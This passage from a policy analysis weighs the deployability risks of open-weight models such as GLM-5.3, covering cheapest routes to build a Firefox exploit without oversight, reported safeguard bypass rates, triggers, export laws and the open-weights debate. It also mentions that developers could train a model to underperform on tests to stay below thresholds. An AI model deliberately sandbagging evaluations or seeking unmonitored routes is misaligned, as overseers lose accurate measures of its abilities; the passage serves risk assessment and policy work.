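A profile keeps the measurements separate, so a reader can see that a model is cheap but weak, or capable but easy to shut off. It can also give ranges where estimates disagree, as they do on cyber ability. CAISI put GLM-5.3 about four months behind the best American models, according to Mercer's *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026), while Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts the lag for open-weight models at six to seven months.

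Mercer also reports Anthropic's run of ExploitBench, in which GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. The difference could easily be chance. GLM-5.3's success rate of about 12% is more useful for estimating costs than its headline score, which gives partial credit.

In the finished profile, M marks something that somebody measured or documented, and A marks an estimate that rests on an assumption:

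| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GLM-5.3 | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 76.5 (M, August 2026) | 54.4 (M, August 2026) | Unknown |
| Weights | Not public (M) | Public since 28 August 2026 (M) | Public since 14 August 2026 (M) |
| Size, from heavy compression to 8 bits | Secret | 217–756 GB (M, autumn 2026) | 8.5–28.9 GB (M, August 2026) |
| Buying hardware to run it | Not possible | A$11,000 (compressed, April 2026) to $256,000 (8-bit, processors only, early 2025) (M) | $3,000 for a gaming PC (A, from January 2026 card prices) |
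| Computing for one Firefox exploit | Not tested | About $1,000 through hosts (M, September–October 2026); $1,152–11,500 on a rented server (A) | Not tested |
| Lag behind closed models | None | 4–7 months in cyber ability (M, September–October 2026) | 10–12 months in general ability (A, from older small models) |
| Spread | No known copies | At least 40 modified versions (M, autumn 2026); copies in use unknown | 290,000–6.7 million copies in use (A, from a similar model) |
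| Safeguards | Filters on the service (M); no bypass rate | Bypassed in 64–100% of tests (M, September 2026) | Not tested; assumed removable (A) |
| Who can cut off a user | OpenAI (M) | A host or cloud company, or nobody on private hardware (M) | The same (M) |

Missing measurements matter as much as the available ones. Qwen3.8-27B is the easiest of the three models to run privately, so its missing ExploitBench score is the most urgent one to obtain.

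A profile leaves the decision to the reader, who may rely on whichever row suits them. Z.ai could point to the price of a server, and a competitor to the bypass rate. To prevent this, the people using the profile should agree before they see the figures on which rows they will base the decision.

### Judging a model by its easiest route

An attacker needs only one way in, so an average over all the ways is the wrong calculation. The analyst should instead add up everything that each route costs and take the lowest total:

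cost to the actor = lowest total cost among the routes that meet the stated conditions

For the criminal group that wants to use GLM-5.3 against Firefox, the routes are:

| Route | Cost of the first exploit, without set-up | Who could interfere |
|---|---|---|
| Z.ai or another host | About $1,000 | The host, which can read the requests |
| Rented server | $1,152–11,500 | The cloud company, which normally can't read them |
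| Own desktop, compressed copy | About A$11,000; may not work | Nobody |
| Own server, 8-bit copy | At least $256,000 | Nobody |

The result depends on the conditions. Without any, the cost is about $1,000. If the condition is that nobody else can read the requests, the cost is at least $1,152. If the condition is that nobody else can interfere at all, the group must either risk using the compressed copy or spend more than twelve times its $20,000 budget. "Without oversight" could mean either of the last two conditions, so anyone who uses the phrase needs to specify which one they mean.

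Analysts can also apply the rule to all available models at once, which gives a baseline for judging a new model's marginal risk.

The rule can understate the true cost because it relies on the lowest estimate. Suppose three routes each cost $10,000, and each estimate is equally likely to be half the true figure, correct, or double. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one estimate is $5,000 is 70% (1 − (2/3)^3). The analyst should therefore check the cheapest route a second time and report the next cheapest beside it.

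For most decisions, the best combination is probably a profile as the permanent record and the easiest route as the basis for action.

### Setting a trigger

A trigger is a finding that sets off a response agreed in advance. "A $5,000 budget can complete this harmful task without oversight" is a good start but too vague to check. A testable version might be:

*Two programmers with $5,000 for computing, one month and publicly available tools have at least an even chance of building a working exploit for the current version of Firefox, on machines where nobody else can read their requests.*

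It is a close call whether GLM-5.3 meets this trigger. At $24 an hour, $5,000 rents an eight-processor server for 208 hours. Epoch AI allowed each attempt up to 48 hours at hosts' speeds, so if one attempt is enough, the group can afford it provided its server runs at least 23% as fast. But the group would also need a set-up like Epoch's, which could cost over $95,000 to repeat. The trigger is therefore met only if somebody has published such a set-up, which an analyst tracking only token prices would miss.

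A trigger also has to go off early enough for people to act. If the cost of a task falls by a factor of r each year and a response takes t years, then:

cost at which to act = cost that would be dangerous × r^t

Suppose a task becomes dangerous when its cost falls to $5,000, and defences take six months to prepare. Preparation should then start when the task costs about $11,200 if costs fall fivefold a year, or about $15,800 if they fall tenfold.

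Different findings call for different responses. An illustrative set is:

| Finding | Response |
|---|---|
| A model runs on a $3,000 PC, and nobody has tested it for the harm | Test it |
| A closed model can do the task | Prepare defences before the usual lag runs out |
| An unreleased open-weight model scores about as well as that closed model | Give defenders access first and delay the weights |
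| The model would let a small group do the task unseen for $5,000, and no existing model does | Withhold the weights |

A cheap response can be justified with less certainty than an expensive one. Suppose an attack would cause $100 million of damage. If $1 million of repairs would prevent it, they are worthwhile when the chance of the attack exceeds 1%. If withholding a model would also prevent it but cost legitimate users $50 million, the chance has to exceed 50%. The analyst can therefore start testing and repairs based on the pessimistic end of a cost range, and recommend withholding a model only when most of the range supports it.

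One advantage of benchmark scores over demonstrations is that they are available sooner. Z.ai published GLM-5.3's ExploitBench score two weeks before it released the weights. Epoch's Firefox attacks are far better evidence of danger, but they came after the release, when it was too late to withhold the weights. A demonstration can still justify urgent repairs or stricter checks by hosts.

Triggers should also expire. Mozilla's 27 October fix may have made the Firefox attack harder, so a finding from early October needs retesting before anyone relies on it in December.

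### What laws and policies already measure

Lawmakers mostly use training compute, a model's abilities or whether its weights are public. None of the measures described here includes the cost of running a model.

#### The European Union

The EU AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk, meaning risk that could affect the whole EU market, if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The European Commission can also designate a model below that line using the criteria in Annex XIII, which include the number of parameters (weights), training data and compute, input and output types, benchmark results, autonomy, access to tools, and the number of registered users. The annex presumes a high impact on the market once a model is available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU.

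Two of these criteria, parameter count and registered users, come close to measuring deployability but can mislead. More parameters count towards designation but make a model harder to run. GLM-5.3, with 753 billion parameters, is too large for home computers, while far more people can run the smaller Qwen3.8-27B in private. Nobody has to register to download a model, so a closed service can reach 10,000 registered business users while an open-weight model with many more business users does not.

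The Act exempts providers of open-source models from some paperwork, including technical documentation, unless the model poses systemic risk. The exemption applies only if the licence lets people use, change and share the model freely, so Z.ai's security review for the largest hosts might disqualify GLM-5.3. Özcan and colleagues warn against a two-tier system in which closed models face rigorous scrutiny while equally capable open-weight ones get little.

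#### The United States before 2026

American policy also began with training compute. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set a reporting threshold of 10^26 operations, and CEPA's *Curbing Code* reported early signs that officials would base export controls on computing power too.

In July 2024 the telecommunications agency NTIA advised against restricting open weights for the time being. It thought that open weights let organisations with fewer resources take part in AI research and made the market less dependent on a few large developers. It wanted the government to collect evidence on their risks, judge that evidence against thresholds and be ready to act. Of the official documents described here, this advice is the closest to a programme for monitoring deployability, though it left the thresholds to be set later.

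In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that controlled exports of certain closed weights, again based on training compute. *The Open-Weight Paradox* criticises the rule's broad exclusion for published weights, which left most open-weight development outside the controls. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, days before most companies had to comply.

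#### The United States in 2026

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to any foreign person, even one inside the United States. Khawam (2026) explains in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that Anthropic disabled both models for everyone because it couldn't check every user's nationality in real time. The government lifted the controls nearly three weeks later, after Anthropic agreed to more safeguards.

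*Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026) argues that the restriction was hard to sustain because similar abilities were available elsewhere. They were less available in open-weight models. Z.ai published GLM-5.2 four days after the order, but that model was much weaker at building exploits than even the earlier Mythos Preview. The episode is better evidence of how completely a developer can withdraw a hosted model.

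In August the White House showed leading AI companies a plan for testing advanced models before release. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* that the main exemption was for lower-cost open models. According to Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), only closed American models with state-of-the-art cyber abilities would go through the voluntary tests, although open-weight models could face review later if their abilities jumped.

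The exemption leaves out the models that nobody can withdraw after release, which is backwards in terms of deployability. However, it probably excluded few dangerous models at the time. Hedlin (2026) observes in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that most capable open-weight models are Chinese, and a voluntary American scheme would hardly have applied to those anyway.

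A hardware rule that took effect on 19 November is meant to stop people from getting around chip controls by using data centres in third countries, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) says that data centres with advanced chips need a licence to provide "significant" computing to companies headquartered in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. The rule could hinder a Chinese company that wants to train or host a large model abroad, but it would probably not affect a criminal group that rents one server for two days.

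Khawam concludes that export controls can still reduce the risks of open-weight models, but only if they are applied at the right "chokepoints". The measurements in the profile can help identify these. Before a model's weights are published, one company holds them, and a government can deal with that company. After publication, the government can still deal with the hosts and rental companies that most users of GLM-5.3 need, but there is no comparable chokepoint for Qwen3.8-27B.

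#### China's draft controls

On 16 October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. Mercer reports that the draft would prohibit exports of technology for generating or altering malicious code and restrict exports of technology for finding software flaws. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) adds that the draft covers models sent abroad to run there, but not foreign customers' access through APIs, websites or apps.

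This distinction resembles the one between holding a model and using it as a service, so the draft comes closer to deployability than any of the American rules. But it excludes technology that is already public, so it would not cover GLM-5.3's weights. China also promised simpler licensing for open-source exports, and how strictly officials apply that licensing to new weights will determine how much the controls slow proliferation.

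| Measure | What decides whether it applies | Which part of deployability it uses |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, 10^25 presumption | Training compute | None |
| EU AI Act, Annex XIII | Parameters, users, abilities, compute | Registered users; size, but in the wrong direction |
| US rule of January 2025, withdrawn | Training compute | Public weights, as an exemption |
| US order of June 2026, lifted | Named models and users' nationality | Access to a service |
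| US testing plan of August 2026 | Cyber ability | Public weights, as an exemption |
| Chinese draft of October 2026 | Type of ability | Whether the model runs abroad |
| US chip rule of November 2026 | Location and customer of a data centre | Hardware |

### The dispute over open weights

#### Restricting some weights

The case for restriction is that a developer can't take back the weights of a dangerous model once it has published them, but can still publish a harmless model that it withheld by mistake. Fasano and colleagues judge that GLM-5.3's lax safeguards significantly increase the cyber abilities available to malicious actors, though they accept that defenders benefit too.

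Few people in this debate want a general ban. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* calls banning open models "a terrible idea" but argues there is no reason to exempt them from rules that make developers reduce risks to an acceptable level. It also reports that some American officials had suggested restricting Chinese open models in retaliation for alleged distillation. A rule designed to settle that trade grievance might do little about misuse.

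Withholding a model delays the spread of its abilities only until another developer publishes an equally capable one. If Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights were due in early November, matches GLM-5.3 at building exploits, withholding GLM-5.3 completely would have gained defenders about ten weeks. That delay is useful if they can repair browsers in that time, but of little value if the software takes a year to fix.

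#### Setting conditions for release

Özcan and colleagues propose that developers should have to show a model is safe before publishing its weights, with stricter evidence required for more capable models. They want government AI safety institutes to set the risk thresholds and test methods. One template is the safety case used in Britain, a structured argument that links each claim about a system to evidence. They complain that one company can withhold a model as too dangerous while another publishes a similar one after hardly any testing. In 2025, for example, Anthropic warned that Opus 4 might help people make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, while DeepSeek's open-weight R1 scored higher on general benchmarks. They admit that the comparison is imperfect because general benchmarks don't measure the ability to help make weapons.

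Defining "demonstrated safety" is harder when anyone can retrain a published model. The best available evidence is probably a worst-case test like OpenAI's on gpt-oss-120b, so any permission to publish would depend on a result that goes out of date.

Just Security recommends judging open models one by one. It argues that blanket export controls would destroy open access by forcing developers to identify every user, and would do little about domestic misuse. Individual reviews are fairer but slow, and regulators could at least use a fixed trigger to decide which models need one.

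American law may limit any licensing scheme. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) considers it unclear whether weights count as speech and recommends including free-speech protections regardless. When American officials license speech, courts generally expect clear standards, quick decisions and prompt judicial review. A published numerical trigger would be easier for a judge to check than an official's opinion that a model is dangerous.

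#### Keeping weights open

For some people, the lack of oversight is the main benefit. In Journal of Democracy's *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom*, Alex Gladstein, who trains activists with the Human Rights Foundation, describes a dissident planning a protest. If she asks a hosted chatbot for help, the company holds a record of her questions that a government could demand or a spy could steal. Closed services also generally require a credit card from a trusted bank, which excludes billions of people. She avoids both problems if she runs an open-weight model on her own laptop.

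Gladstein concedes that models small enough for a phone are too weak to run the personal assistants that activists need. The hardware a model requires therefore limits activists as well as attackers. A rule that withheld only the most dangerous large models would leave activists with something like Qwen3.8-27B, so it would affect them only modestly at first. The conflict between stopping attackers and helping activists gets worse as small models catch up with large ones, because a model that runs on an activist's laptop may then also be able to attack a browser.

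The economic argument is about competition. Microsoft (2026) published an industry letter, signed by more than 150 companies, arguing that open weights make advanced AI more accessible and adaptable and that American leadership depends on a strong open ecosystem. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* calls policies that hold back American open-weight models the greatest single potential threat to that leadership. Hedlin instead concludes from the competition with China that the United States should make safer open-weight models a national priority or lose the field to Chinese ones.

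Congress has shown some sympathy. A bill described in The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) would promote American open-source models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones. Nextgov/FCW's *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models* (2026) reported that lobbying continued in December.

Others doubt that denying technology to rivals works at all. Schiffer's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* (2026) argues that export controls can no longer determine who leads in AI. An article in Lawfare calls it a fallacy that the United States can stay ahead by keeping its best models from rivals, but also rejects the idea that the country must avoid regulating AI domestically. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) would drop export controls that fail to achieve their aims and focus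 instead on the firms that provide access to models. That approach would help much more with GLM-5.3, which most people use through a host, than with a model that runs at home.

Many participants have money at stake. NVIDIA, whose chief executive promoted the industry letter, sells the processors that run open-weight models, while Anthropic sells closed models that compete with them. The size of the public benefit is also uncertain. Özcan and colleagues found few studies of what open-weight models contribute to the economy, so they relied on comparisons, such as an estimate that open-source software adds about 2.2% to national incomes in the long run.

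The three camps disagree partly about values, such as how much privacy is worth, and no measurement will settle that. They also disagree about two things an analyst can estimate: whether a restriction would gain defenders weeks or years, and whether small models are good enough for legitimate users.

### When people game the measurements

Developers have reasons both to exaggerate a model's ability and to play it down. CAISI (2026) reports that Z.ai's market value rose about tenfold after its shares were listed, reaching $65 billion in July 2026, although its 2025 revenue was $105 million. Investors who pay that much expect strong models, so a high benchmark score is valuable. If the same score triggered a ban on publishing the weights, a developer might prefer a lower one, and could get it by training the model to do badly on the test or by setting a short time limit for the test.

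Tracking models by name can also mislead. GLM-5.3-Flash became popular on OpenRouter as "Ox Alpha" before Z.ai confirmed what it was, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. A count of users by model name would have missed its users from that period. Z.ai also released Flash under the plain MIT licence, without the security review for large hosts that it attached to GLM-5.3. A trigger should therefore apply to any model that reaches a stated ability, whatever its name.

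Any fixed threshold gives developers a reason to stay just below it. For example, if regulators reviewed only models with at least 30 billion weights, a developer could avoid review by building a model with 29 billion. Analysts can look for this by counting the models just above and just below the threshold. If 40 models have between 28 and 30 billion weights and only five have between 30 and 32 billion, developers are probably avoiding review. Regulators can reduce the incentive by using several criteria, keeping some tests private and checking a random sample of models below the threshold.

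### What to publish and who should hold the data

A detailed deployability report could help criminals by identifying the cheapest adequate computer, the compressed version of a model that loses the least ability, and the host that keeps no logs. But keeping all of this secret would prevent outsiders from checking the work, and much of the information is already public.

A reasonable rule is to withhold whatever an attacker would find expensive to reproduce. Anyone can calculate GLM-5.3's memory needs in a minute, so hiding them protects nobody. Under this rule, Epoch's finished set-up for attacking Firefox should be withheld, because it would save a group most of the cost of its first exploit. Researchers can publish the cost and success of such an attack without the tools, after reporting any previously unknown flaws to the software's maintainers. A list of hosts that ignore misuse should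 go to the hosts and the authorities before it is published.

The data needed for better measurements are spread among companies with interests of their own. Hugging Face has the detailed download records, and according to Journal of Democracy, NVIDIA has acquired the company. If so, a company that sells processors would control the best evidence on how far open-weight models have spread. Hosts know how many tokens each model produces, and developers of closed models know how many accounts they have banned.

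Governments aren't neutral either. According to Xinhua, the White House did not intend to publish its testing plan, so outsiders can't check which models it covers or why. A government may also want to use a newly found flaw for spying instead of having it fixed.

One option is for a testing institute such as CAISI or its British counterpart, AISI, to hold confidential figures from every host and publish only totals. Independent researchers could audit the figures under contract. A separate body could set the thresholds for action, so that the same organization would not both choose a threshold and measure whether a model had crossed it.

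The institute should collect as little as possible about users. It needs to know, for example, that a host served GLM-5.3 to 4,000 accounts last month, but not who they were or what they asked. A central store of names and questions would endanger Gladstein's dissident, and a thief or a later government could misuse it. Hosts can add up their own figures and send only the totals, merging small groups so that nobody can identify the only three users in a country.
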